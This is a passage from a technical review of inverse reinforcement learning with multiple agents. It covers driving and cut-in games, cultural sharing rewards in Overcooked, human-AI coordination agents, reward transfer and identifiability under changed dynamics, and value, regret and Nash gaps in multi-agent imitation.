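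The fitted paths were 1.00 metre from the real ones on average. When the model knew only each vehicle's route, its error on 96 vehicles it had not seen was 7.42 metres. In a further test that repeatedly split the data into training and test parts, it was more accurate than each of the alternatives:

| Alternative | Extra error compared with the game (metres) |
|---|---|
| SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator | 3.61 |
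| An IRL model in which drivers do not anticipate self-interested responses | 0.93 |
| The same costs, with each driver planning independently | 0.33 |
| The same costs, with all drivers cooperating | 0.32 |

The last two rows show how much the game contributes, because these variants differ from the full model only in how the drivers take account of one another. The improvement is about a third of a metre, which is statistically significant but small compared with an error of more than seven metres. Most of the 0.93-metre advantage over IRL must therefore come from other parts of the model.

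The recordings also contain little information about how strongly drivers avoid collisions. For each vehicle on a crossing route, the cost includes

(w/6) Σ exp(−d²/18)

where w is the driver's conflict weight, d is the predicted distance between the two vehicles in metres, and the sum covers predictions 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds ahead. At a distance of 3 metres, the exponential is 0.61. At 10 metres it is 0.004, so a driver who keeps well clear of others behaves in much the same way whether w is high or low.

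Khakpour and colleagues found that their data could not determine this weight because the recorded drivers were careful. When they simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, 43% ended in a collision. They eliminated the collisions by choosing the conflict and steering weights themselves to meet safety and comfort targets, and by strengthening a separate penalty for contact.

*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) studies a more aggressive manoeuvre, the *cut-in*, in which a driver moves into a small gap in the next lane and may force the car behind to brake. Song models this as a game where one driver chooses to cut in or stay, and the other chooses to yield or keep going. The method infers both drivers' rewards from recordings of German motorways, assuming a quantal response equilibrium.

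With the best learned rewards, up to 51.0% of the predicted cut-ins happened, and the models detected up to 49.0% of actual cut-ins. An earlier model with the same equilibrium but a fixed reward formula was right about only 4.4% of its predicted cut-ins. That model was designed for lane changes in general, so some of the difference may come from specialising in cut-ins rather than from learning the reward.

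Always predicting that the driver will stay might be about as accurate as the best models, whose overall accuracy is just over 75%. If one model had both this accuracy and the other two figures, about a quarter of the situations must have ended in a cut-in. If a car braked whenever that model predicted a cut-in, about half of its braking would be unnecessary.

Both studies tested only prediction or simulation, without putting an automated car among human drivers. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the further step of inferring what drivers want when they merge and then designing the automated car's policy accordingly.

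### Learning how much a group shares

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine could learn how generous a group of people is by watching them play. The study recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They played a version of Overcooked in which each player had their own kitchen and score. The player on the left had onions close to the stove, while the player on the right had to walk much further for them. The left player could help by putting an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but lost time for their own cooking by doing so. Participants didn't know that a program controlled the other chef.

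In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Individuals varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. In a later round, participants who had received help from the other chef shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the amount the others shared hardly changed.

The researchers then used maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network to learn one reward function for each group. They trained on 2,958 short recordings from the first round, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the shared counter. In both learned rewards, having onions in one's own pot was worth 1. The other chef having an onion was worth 0.08 in the reward learned from White participants and 0.27 in the one learned from Latino participants.

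Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the difference carried over by applying the rewards to six new kitchen layouts without further training. They compared the average reward along a path that shares an onion with the average along a path that cooks it. Sharing was relatively more rewarding under the Latino group's reward in every layout. No people played in these layouts, so the test doesn't show whether the learned difference matches what people would have done.

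A second test used a different situation. An agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lose 1 or 2 units to expenses, and the first agent decides whether to give 1 unit to the other. Both are paid from time to time, but the first agent earns more. The researchers translated the learned reward by hand, treating "onions in pot" as "I have money" and "other agent has onion" as "the other agent has money". At each step, the first agent therefore receives

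1 if it has money, plus w if the other agent has money

where w is 0.08 or 0.27. It also loses 1 whenever its own balance falls to zero. After ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward, the agent with the Latino group's value donated more often.

This result was almost inevitable. If two agents discount later steps and maximise rewards that differ only in w, the one with the larger w can't leave a recipient without money for longer than the one with the smaller w does. The experiment does illustrate an advantage of learning rewards over behavioural cloning, because an agent that only copies someone's movements in the kitchen has no way to decide about donations. But the researchers had to decide that an onion in the pot corresponds to money in hand.

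*Culturally-attuned AI* acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether the two groups of people would differ in the donation game. It also describes a finding that Maasai men in East Africa play a trust game differently when researchers present it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A value learned from the soup task may therefore not apply to decisions about money, even for the same people.

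Each reward also describes a group rather than its individual members. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Men shared more than women, by about twice the difference between the two cultural groups, and men made up 48% of the Latino participants but only 22% of the White participants. The Latino group still shared more when the researchers controlled for gender. However, the researchers learned the rewards from each group's combined recordings, so the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 may partly reflect gender.

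### Copying the partner and keeping the known reward

In the standard version of Overcooked, both players earn 20 points for every soup, so the reward is known, but an agent still needs to know how its partner will behave. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways for a robot to learn this about a person. It can treat the person as a black box and learn to predict their actions, or it can assume that the person pursues goals and infer those goals, as IRL does.

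Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a black-box approach in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They recorded 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and used behavioural cloning to build a simulated human player. They then used reinforcement learning on the real score to train an agent alongside this player, which they treated as a fixed part of the environment. They used cloning throughout because human models made with GAIL had performed worse than cloned ones in early trials.

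The alternative agents had trained only with copies of themselves or with a group of other agents. Such agents coordinate very well with each other but develop habits that people don't share. In a kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor, for example, they moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction and kept bumping into people who didn't. The agent trained with the cloned player could lead or follow, depending on what it was carrying.

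In simulation, Carroll and colleagues tested the agents with a second cloned player, made from separate recordings. The agent that trained with the first clone did best. An agent that only imitated people generally did worse than that agent but better than the self-trained agents, which suggests that using the known reward improved performance beyond imitation alone.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the three trained agents. The agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher overall. It beat the other agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two, where the clone was a poor model of human play. In some cases it scored significantly higher with a person than two people did together. Its advantage over the other agents was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the self-trained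 agents' habits. The clone couldn't adapt, so the agent that trained with it never learned to make use of a partner who does.

Even a rough copy of a person can therefore help an agent work with real people, but relying on one too closely is risky. In the same paper, a planner did well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner, but it could get stuck in loops when it used a clone that differed from the partner.

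None of the studies of learned rewards described above compares its method with training an agent on a known reward alongside a cloned partner. In Overcooked, inferring the reward would mean estimating something the designers already know. In the onion task, a designer could give points for correct sorting but would still have to decide how much to penalize clashes at the conveyor. In a crowd, there is no agreed score. Learned rewards are more useful in the last two cases, but it is also harder to measure whether the resulting robot makes people better off.

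Later work found that agents can learn to cooperate with people in Overcooked without recordings of human play. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent in many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with varied partners. They first trained several agents in automatically generated kitchens, each playing with a copy of itself. They then trained a new agent with these partners, including versions saved early in their training to represent less skilled players. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does.

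Seventy-three people played with this agent and five other agents in two of the standard kitchens. This agent scored significantly higher than any of the others, even though it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the others had. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. In simulated play, it changed what it did with an onion depending on how skilled its partner was. With people, its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched how much experience they said they had.

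Unlike the pedestrian and driving studies, the experiment gives direct evidence of better teamwork with people. But it doesn't show that human recordings are unnecessary, because none of the six agents had trained with a cloned human partner. Zhang and colleagues used clones only as test partners in simulation.

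## Whether a learned reward survives a change of environment

Zhang and colleagues' agent could work in kitchens where it had never trained, but its designers already knew how much reward a soup should earn. A robot that had inferred its reward from recordings would use that reward to compute a new policy in the new kitchen. That policy would help only if the reward still favoured the right behaviour there. In this section, only the surroundings change, and the other agents keep their policies.

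### Two rewards and a pair of doors

An expert stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to room A, which the expert values, and the right door leads to room B, which the expert doesn't. The expert always goes left, and the episode ends after one step in a room. Two rewards explain this equally well:

| | Going left | Going right | Being in A | Being in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for being in A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
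| Reward for going left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, going left has a return of 0.9 under both rewards, and going right has a return of 0, so more recordings from this corridor can't distinguish the two rewards. But if a builder swaps the doors, a learner with the first reward goes right and reaches A, while a learner with the second goes left and reaches B.

The second reward is the first plus potential shaping, with Φ equal to 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else. Shaping adds 0.9 to the step into A and subtracts 1 from the step after it, which turns the first row of the table into the second. The learned reward attaches the bonus to going left. If the bonus depended on the room the agent reached, it would move to the right-hand action along with room A, and the shaping would be harmless in any building.

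In general, an observer who writes the reward as a function of state and action replaces Φ(s′) with its average under the old dynamics P. Under new dynamics P′, the reward for action a in state s is then off by

γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. After the swap, the reward for going left is 0.9 too high and the reward for going right is 0.9 too low. The error can be large if the dynamics change a lot or if Φ differs greatly between states.

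### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the single-agent method that Yu and colleagues later extended to games. To make the learned reward transferable, they made it depend only on the current state. The learner then can't assign a reward to an action such as going left, so it can account for the expert's choice only by assigning a higher reward to one state than to another.

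Fu and colleagues' proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state. If the learned reward leads to the same policy as the true one, the two must differ by γf(s′) − f(s) for some function f. Since both rewards depend only on the state, this difference can't depend on the action. So when each action in a state always leads to the same next state, f must be equal in all the states that the agent can reach in one step from s. In the corridor, f(A) must equal f(B). If chains of these equalities connect all the states, f is constant and the learned reward differs from the true reward only by a constant. Fu and colleagues also state that a reward must depend only on the state to survive every change of dynamics, but they overlook shaping that depends on the state actually reached.

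"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method by training new policies on learned rewards in changed environments. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal after a wall had moved. It did so consistently only with the version of the method whose rewards depended on the state alone. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked.

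In another task, the method learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled the robot's two front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl with the hind legs and scored 130.3, while the policy that GAIL had learned with four working legs scored −58.8. The learned reward preserved the goal, but a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice as high.

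Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also make imitation worse in an unchanged environment. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8 and the state-only version 891.9. A state-only reward can't directly penalise effort, and with one, Jeon and colleagues' "speaker" could not learn which messages to send.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, considered the restriction too strict. Their method keeps actions in the reward but first compresses each state and action into a representation that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, the method achieved higher returns than the adversarial methods they compared it with.

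### Demonstrations from several environments

An observer who can record the expert with the doors in both arrangements doesn't need to restrict the reward. The expert goes left in one layout and right in the other, which rules out a reward for going left. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an experimenter who rearranges a maze to learn about the agent inside. An experimenter who can present any environment needs only a small number of them to remove all the ambiguity that such experiments can remove.

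Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when two environments are enough for noisy experts with known policies. Any remaining error in the reward must be a shaping bonus in both environments at once:

γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s)

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in each environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, this gives 100 equations in 40 unknowns. If the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, only constant functions solve them, and the reward is known up to a constant.

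Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave an exact test for whether two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each environment with S states has S independent shaping directions. The two environments are enough if and only if their combined directions include 2S − 1 independent ones. The number is one short of 2S because adding a constant to the reward counts as shaping in both environments.

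*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that passing this test is not enough when the observer has only a finite set of recordings. In its example, the expert moves between two rooms and gets a reward of 1 for each step in room A. In the first environment, the next room is B with probability 75%, whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 25%, but one of the two actions in room B raises it slightly.

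The expert's actions make almost no difference, so it chooses almost at random in both environments. The opposite reward, −1 for each step in A, fits this behaviour almost perfectly. The two environments still pass the exact test, however small the difference between the actions. But the two rewards lead to different behaviour in a third environment, where one action leads out of A, the other stays there, and both actions in B lead to A. With a rationality parameter of 1, the expert would leave A about 34% of the time, and a learner with the opposite reward about 64%.

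This example also contradicts the state-only theorem of Fu and colleagues, which they stated without requiring actions to have deterministic outcomes. Both rewards depend only on the room, and the first environment satisfies the theorem's condition on links between states. Yet the two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the first environment and different behaviour in the third.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no test with an angle. The possible shaping bonuses in each environment form a flat subspace of the space of all rewards, and the angles between two such subspaces measure how different they are. The smallest angle is always 0 because both subspaces contain the constants, so the important one is the second smallest, θ. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, a policy trained on it loses at most

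ε / [c sin²(θ/2)]

in any environment with the same states and actions. Here c is a constant that depends on the environments and the experts' randomness. Reducing θ from 90° to 10° makes this bound about 66 times larger. The bound can also be large because c is small. Under the standard maximum-entropy rule with four actions and γ = 0.9, one factor in 1/c is 4¹², or nearly 17 million. These are worst-case figures, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

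An experiment on a windy grid confirmed the general pattern. One expert demonstrated with a north wind and the other with an east wind, and the learned reward was then tested with a south wind, or with no wind and rearranged controls. The reward transferred better when the training winds were stronger, because the two experts' dynamics then differed more.

With a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour could guarantee transfer only to environments with similar dynamics. The loss depends on the largest angle between the old and new environments and on how much the possible rewards can differ in size. Limiting the size of the reward rules out the enormous values of Φ that Skalse and Abate's worst cases relied on, so the result is compatible with their warning about tiny errors in the dynamics.

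### Choosing where to demonstrate

Changing a simulator's settings is often easier than asking an expert for another demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose from a list of environments before each demonstration. The learner first tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly each environment's best policy depends on the uncertain parts of the reward, and asks for a demonstration where this dependence is greatest. After watching the expert in the original corridor, it would choose the corridor with swapped doors, because the expert would act differently there under each of the two remaining rewards.

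Villin and colleagues proved that the largest loss in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. After the initial round, this rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. In environments outside the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects, because the best policy there may depend on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

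They tested this in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training environments and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the largest loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100. The first column covers training environments that all differed from each other by similar amounts, and the second covers sets in which some were much more alike than others.

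| | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial round | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Recording demonstrations in several environments made a large difference in the first column, while choosing the environments carefully mattered more in the second. In both columns, IRL did worse than copying the expert when the demonstrations came from only one environment. This is strong evidence against assuming that a learned reward transfers better than a copied policy. However, the test was hard for IRL because the environments were random and the learner had no features from which to infer that similar states should have similar rewards.

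Villin and colleagues also used 100 small mazes with three possible goals. When the learner actively chose the mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what it achieved with 100 when it took them in turn. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. When such a maze was otherwise open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that the reachable cells were equally rewarding. The method has so far worked only in small environments with a finite number of states, and it assumes that the learner knows the relevant features and how noisy the expert is.

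A teacher who knows the true reward can choose the lessons instead. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) considered demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories, corrections and emergency stops. They proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For instance, if every route through a kitchen crosses the same number of wet tiles at the same times, no feedback about those routes can reveal how much the teacher dislikes wet tiles. The teacher can reveal this by giving feedback in a kitchen that has both wet and dry routes.

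Their algorithm lists all the constraints on the reward that feedback in the training environments could provide. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints, then chooses individual pieces of feedback in the same way. In a grid world, rewards taught this way led to no loss in ten new layouts, whichever type of feedback the teacher used. In a second world with lava, the loss was close to zero. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to larger losses in both worlds. The new layouts came from the same generator as the training layouts, so the test covers ordinary variation more than unexpected changes.

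### Choosing a reward without new environments

If the observer has recordings from only one environment, many rewards remain possible. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposed using the average of a bounded part of this feasible set, with the bounds chosen so that each possible expert policy gets equal weight. For an expert who always takes the best action, this average assigns reward 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 to all other actions in that state.

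We can see why by writing any reward in terms of the long-run value V of each state and the advantage A of each action:

r(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The average gives V and −V equal weight, so the state values cancel and leave only the advantages, which favour the expert's actions. In the corridor, averaging gives a reward for going left, which sends the learner to B after the swap. Lazzati and Metelli observed similar behaviour on a grid where they reversed the effect of every arrow. The learner tended to repeat the expert's recorded actions, although these now moved it in the opposite direction.

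They present this as a compromise for situations with no other information, and prove that a finite number of trajectories is enough to find the average reward exactly. For an expert who visits 20 states, each in at least 5% of trajectories, their bound gives about 120 trajectories for 95% confidence. The guarantee applies to the average reward, which may be far from the expert's true reward.

Another option is to assume part of the reward. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward in every state under a chosen policy, for example by fixing the reward for giving a patient no treatment. This selects a single reward from the feasible set. The method transfers the expert's goal correctly only if the fixed values are right. Setting the rewards for going right and for being in either room to 0, for instance, would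 again produce a reward for going left.

Hao and colleagues studied the statistical errors that remain after this choice. The usual approach estimates the reward from the old environment and then uses it to compute values in the new one, so any error left by the first calculation enters the second as part of the reward. Their *coupled* method solves both sets of equations together, which removes the direct effect of small errors of this kind, but errors in estimating either environment's dynamics remain.

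They compared the two approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. With 2,500 recorded episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one, coupling reduced the average squared error in the estimated state values for the new environment from 83.38 to 6.74. The loss from choosing worse treatments fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Coupling therefore made predictions of how well patients would do much more accurate, but barely improved the choice of treatments.

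### States the experts never visited

Even a reward with no hidden shaping can fail if the new policy reaches unfamiliar states. Suppose the corridor gets 100 new doors, each leading to a room worth 0 to the expert. The learner knows that A is worth 1 but has to guess the value of the new rooms from their appearance. If its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, each room has a 2.3% chance of looking better than A. The chance that at least one room looks better is 21% with ten rooms and 90% with 100.

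A learner that examined only a few rooms would probably still choose A, but one that searched them all would usually find an overvalued room and go there. A stronger optimiser can therefore do worse on the true reward, because it is better at finding the errors in the learned one. Checking the reward on the experts' recordings doesn't reveal this problem, since the recordings contain none of the new rooms.

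The error bounds that Hao and colleagues derived for the coupled method depend on this kind of coverage. They include a ratio, which is how often the best new policy visits a state and takes a given action there, divided by how often that state-action pair appears in the old recordings. If a pair makes up 20% of the new policy's steps but 0.1% of the recordings, the ratio is 200. The bounds give no guarantee for a pair that is missing from the recordings.

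Recordings of other agents can fill some of the gaps. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) considers agents with different rewards who share an environment without interacting. For example, when a train line closes, commuters choose new routes according to how much they care about speed, cost and crowding. Even if one commuter has never used the replacement line, the recordings include others who have.

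The method assumes that a small number of shared patterns explain all the agents' choices. For each state and action, the logarithm of the odds of choosing that action over a reference action is a weighted sum of these patterns, and each agent has its own weights. The algorithm learns the patterns and weights together, then calculates a reward for each pattern. An agent's reward is approximately the sum of these rewards, using that agent's weights, so the most demanding calculations depend on the number of patterns instead of the number of agents. As in Hao and colleagues' method, the observer must fix part of the reward in advance.

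An agent doesn't need to visit every state, but the agents who visit each state must have sufficiently varied preferences. If only people who care about cost use a station, their choices can't show how someone who hates crowds would behave there. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting recordings from the agents who provided the most information about a particular pattern. Errors along that pattern grew more than when they deleted the same number of recordings without targeting those agents.

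They then measured transfer in a simulated recommendation system. They removed more and more of each user's favourite genre from the suggestions, which put users in situations that were rare or absent in those users' recordings. Two methods that learned each user's reward separately lost about 17 percentage points of normalised return for every additional 10% of time spent in states the user had not visited. With pooled recordings, the return showed no clear decline.

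This is direct evidence that poor coverage harms transfer and that pooling can help. However, the simulated users' true rewards were combinations of four underlying preferences, which suits the assumption of shared patterns. The other agents' recordings also covered the states that were new to each user, and pooling offers much less protection in a state that nobody has visited.

### Changed environments with several agents

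Most of this theory is for single agents. It can apply to a game through the reduction to one problem per agent if the other agents keep exactly the same policies and the old and new environments have the same states and actions. The theory then covers only each agent's reward averaged over the others' actions.

A new layout usually changes how the other agents behave. If someone moves the stove, the second cook won't keep walking to where the stove used to be. The cook's recorded policy may not cover the new situations, so the robot has to extrapolate both its own reward and its partner's behaviour.

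Adding agents can also make a learned reward unusable or less reliable. A reward function that takes the positions of three robots has no input for a fourth. One based on shared features, such as the distance to the nearest robot, can still assign a reward when four robots try to get through the same doorway, but that reward is an extrapolation if the demonstrations never showed this situation.

Two of the multi-agent experiments described earlier tested parts of this problem. Jeon and colleagues trained new policies on their learned rewards, but only in the original environment. Oliveira and colleagues scored chosen paths in new kitchen layouts, but didn't train new policies there. Even if a learned reward ranks two chosen paths correctly, a policy trained on it can find a third path that scores higher but is worse for everyone in the kitchen.

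## Whether a learned reward survives a change in the other agents

If a new cook replaces the second one in the same kitchen, a reward that fit the old recordings perfectly may still make the robot a bad partner for the new cook. Even an exactly correct reward can fail, because it doesn't specify which habits people share. A familiar partner may also do something that isn't in any recording.

### A reward that depends on the old partner

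As before, a hunter whose partner chooses Stag 89% of the time has averaged values of 2.67 for Stag and 0.11 for Hare. Suppose a learner adopts these averages as its reward, which is the best that the published version of multi-agent adversarial IRL could do, and then hunts with other partners:

| New partner's probability of Stag | True average for Stag | True average for Hare | Learner's choice |
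|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 2.67 | 0.11 | Stag |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | Stag |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | Stag |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 | Stag |

With the last partner, the learner earns 0.3 per hunt when it could earn 0.9. If it follows the quantal rule with β = 1, it picks Stag 93% of the time, but it would pick Stag only 35% of the time if it used the real payoffs. Watching the new partner doesn't help, because the learned reward doesn't take the partner's action as an input. Tests with partners who choose Stag more than 25% of the time wouldn't reveal the mistake.

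A reward for each joint action could in principle solve this. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* trains such a reward, but many payoff tables have the right average, so a penalty has to select one. If it selects the table with the smallest sum of squares, the hunter's learned payoff is 2.95 for hunting the stag together and 0.02 for hunting the hare together, although the true payoffs are 3 and 1. The old partner hunted the hare so rarely that the second payoff hardly affected the average. With the partner who chooses Stag 10% of the time, the learned payoffs give about 0.6 for Stag and 0.03 for Hare, so the learner still makes the wrong choice. The learner would need recordings with partners who behave differently enough to correct the table.

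In a game with several steps, a new partner also changes the dynamics that the agent faces. If the old cook always put clean pans on the left shelf and the new one puts them on the right, a robot rewarded for reaching left goes to the wrong shelf, as in the corridor with swapped doors. The guarantees for new environments don't fully cover this case, because the averaged reward also changes.

### Conventions

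Two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each driver keeps to their own left or their own right. They pass safely if they choose the same side and crash if they don't:

| | Driver 2: left | Driver 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: left** | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |
| **Driver 1: right** | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a learner watches British drivers, who keep left, and recovers this table exactly. Both drivers keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria with the same payoffs, so the reward doesn't favor either. A group of cars trained together on this reward might learn to keep right. They would pass each other safely, but any one of them would crash on a British road. Assuming the drivers are noisy doesn't fix this. Under the quantal rule, the equilibrium is unique if β is below 0.2 for both drivers, but in that equilibrium they choose sides at random and crash half the time.

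The recordings did contain the convention of keeping left, and a cloned driver would follow it. A learner with an averaged reward would too, because beside drivers who always keep left, left is worth 0 and right is worth −10. Both would crash in France, where people drive on the right. The exact reward is more useful there, because a learner that has it can see people keeping right and work out that it should do the same.

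To drive safely, the learner needs both the reward and a prediction of what other people will do. Carroll and colleagues' self-trained Overcooked agents had the exact reward but lacked such a prediction, so they kept bumping into people.

The problem remains even when one outcome is better for everyone. In a stag hunt, both hunters would prefer to catch the stag, so a learner might assume that people hunt stags. If the learner joins a village where everyone hunts hares, it earns 0 per hunt by hunting stags alone, instead of the 1 it would earn by hunting hares.

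### Value gap, regret gap and Nash gap

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, asked how to measure whether a group of learned policies is as good as the experts'. Their example is a navigation app that learns to recommend routes by imitating an earlier version of itself. Let Jᵢ(σ) be driver i's return when everyone follows the recommendations σ, and let σ_E be the expert's recommendations. The *value gap* is

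max over i of [Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ)]

A small value gap is enough if all drivers follow the app. But a driver in a hurry may ignore a long route. Let φ be a rule for departing from the recommendations. The *regret* of σ is the most that any one driver could gain from such a rule while the others obey:

Regret(σ) = max over i and φ of [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ)]

The *regret gap* is Regret(σ) − Regret(σ_E). When agents choose independently, without an app to coordinate them, the regret is the *Nash gap*:

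max over i and πᵢ of [Vᵢ(πᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂)]

where π̂ stands for the learned policies and πᵢ for any policy that agent i might switch to. Experts in a Nash equilibrium have zero regret, so in that case the regret gap and the Nash gap are equal. (Papers on two-player zero-sum games often add up the two players' possible gains instead of taking the larger one.)

If the expert hunters always go for the stag, the gaps for three pairs of learned policies are:

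| Learned policies | Value gap | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both Stag | 0 | 0 |
| Both Hare | 2 | 0 |
| One Stag, one Hare | 3 | 3 |

The second row shows that a pair of policies can have a Nash gap of zero and still do badly. Each hunter gets 2 less than the experts do, and neither can recover any of that loss by changing only its own policy. Tang and colleagues proved that the value gap and the regret gap are always equal when there is a single agent, so the distinction matters only in games.

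Neither gap measures how well a single learned agent does among people. If cars learn from British drivers but end up driving on the right, both gaps are zero, because both are computed as if the other cars also followed the learned policies. But a single learned car among British drivers gets a reward of −10.

### A deviation into an unrecorded state

Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three terms:

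Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ) = [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ_E, φ)] + [Jᵢ(σ_E, φ) − Jᵢ(σ_E)] + [Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ)]

The last bracket is driver i's value gap, which good imitation makes small. The middle bracket is what the driver would gain by deviating from the expert's recommendations, and the learner can't change it. The first bracket compares the learned recommendations with the expert's while driver i is deviating.

Suppose a driver gets a reward of 10 for obeying either version of the app. Taking a shortcut gives a reward of 9 with the old version, which responds by sending other cars the same way, and 14 with the new version, which doesn't. The three terms are 5, −1 and 0, so the driver gains 4 by disobeying the new version. Recordings of obedient drivers don't show how the old version responded to shortcuts, so the learner can't copy that response.

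Tang and colleagues built a game in which this is the only problem. Two agents share the same reward for H steps. At the start, the experts both choose action a₁ and follow a path on which every state is worth 0. If agent 1 chose a₂ instead, the pair would enter a side state, where the experts would both choose a₃ and agent 1 would gain nothing by deviating. But the experts never enter the side state, so the recordings don't show this.

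A learner copies the recorded path exactly and guesses that both agents should choose a₁ in the side state. Agent 1 can choose a₂ at the start and again in the side state, while agent 2 follows the learned policy and chooses a₁. This leads to a second path, where the states are worth 1 each and H − 2 in total. The learner's value gap is zero under any reward because it matches the experts' occupancy measure, but its regret gap is H − 2, which is 98 in a game of 100 steps.

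This deviation makes both agents better off because they share their reward. A deviation would help one agent at another's expense only if their interests were opposed. The example still proves that agents can have a large incentive to abandon policies that look perfectly copied.

### What matching the experts can guarantee

Tang and colleagues also asked what happens if the experts do visit every state, each with probability at least β. They assumed that a single wrong step costs at most u, provided the experts' recommendations apply afterwards. If the learner's average imitation error is ε, the regret gap of a cloned joint policy is at most proportional to

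εuH / β

With ε = 0.001, u = 2 and H = 100, the numerator is 0.2. If the rarest state has a probability of 0.0001, the bound is 2,000, ignoring constants, although rewards between −1 and 1 already limit the gap to 200. The bound is large because the learner can make most of its errors in the rarest state, and a deviating agent can lead the group there.

The same bound applies to *joint IRL*, which treats the whole group as one agent with a shared reward. It repeatedly picks the reward on which the experts most outscore the learner, then trains the learner on it. Its bound on the value gap grows in proportion to H, while cloning's grows in proportion to H², because the learner practises in the environment and experiences the consequences of its own errors. Joint IRL has no such advantage for the regret gap, because nobody deviates during the practice. Tang and colleagues constructed a game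 in which both methods do as badly as the bound allows. Their result covers the policy that joint IRL returns, but not an agent that keeps the reward and makes a new plan after someone has deviated.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that if the experts are in a Nash equilibrium and visit every state, a learner that matches the frequency of every joint action in every state recovers their policies exactly, and its Nash gap is zero. Matching only how often each state occurs is not enough, even when the experts visit every state.

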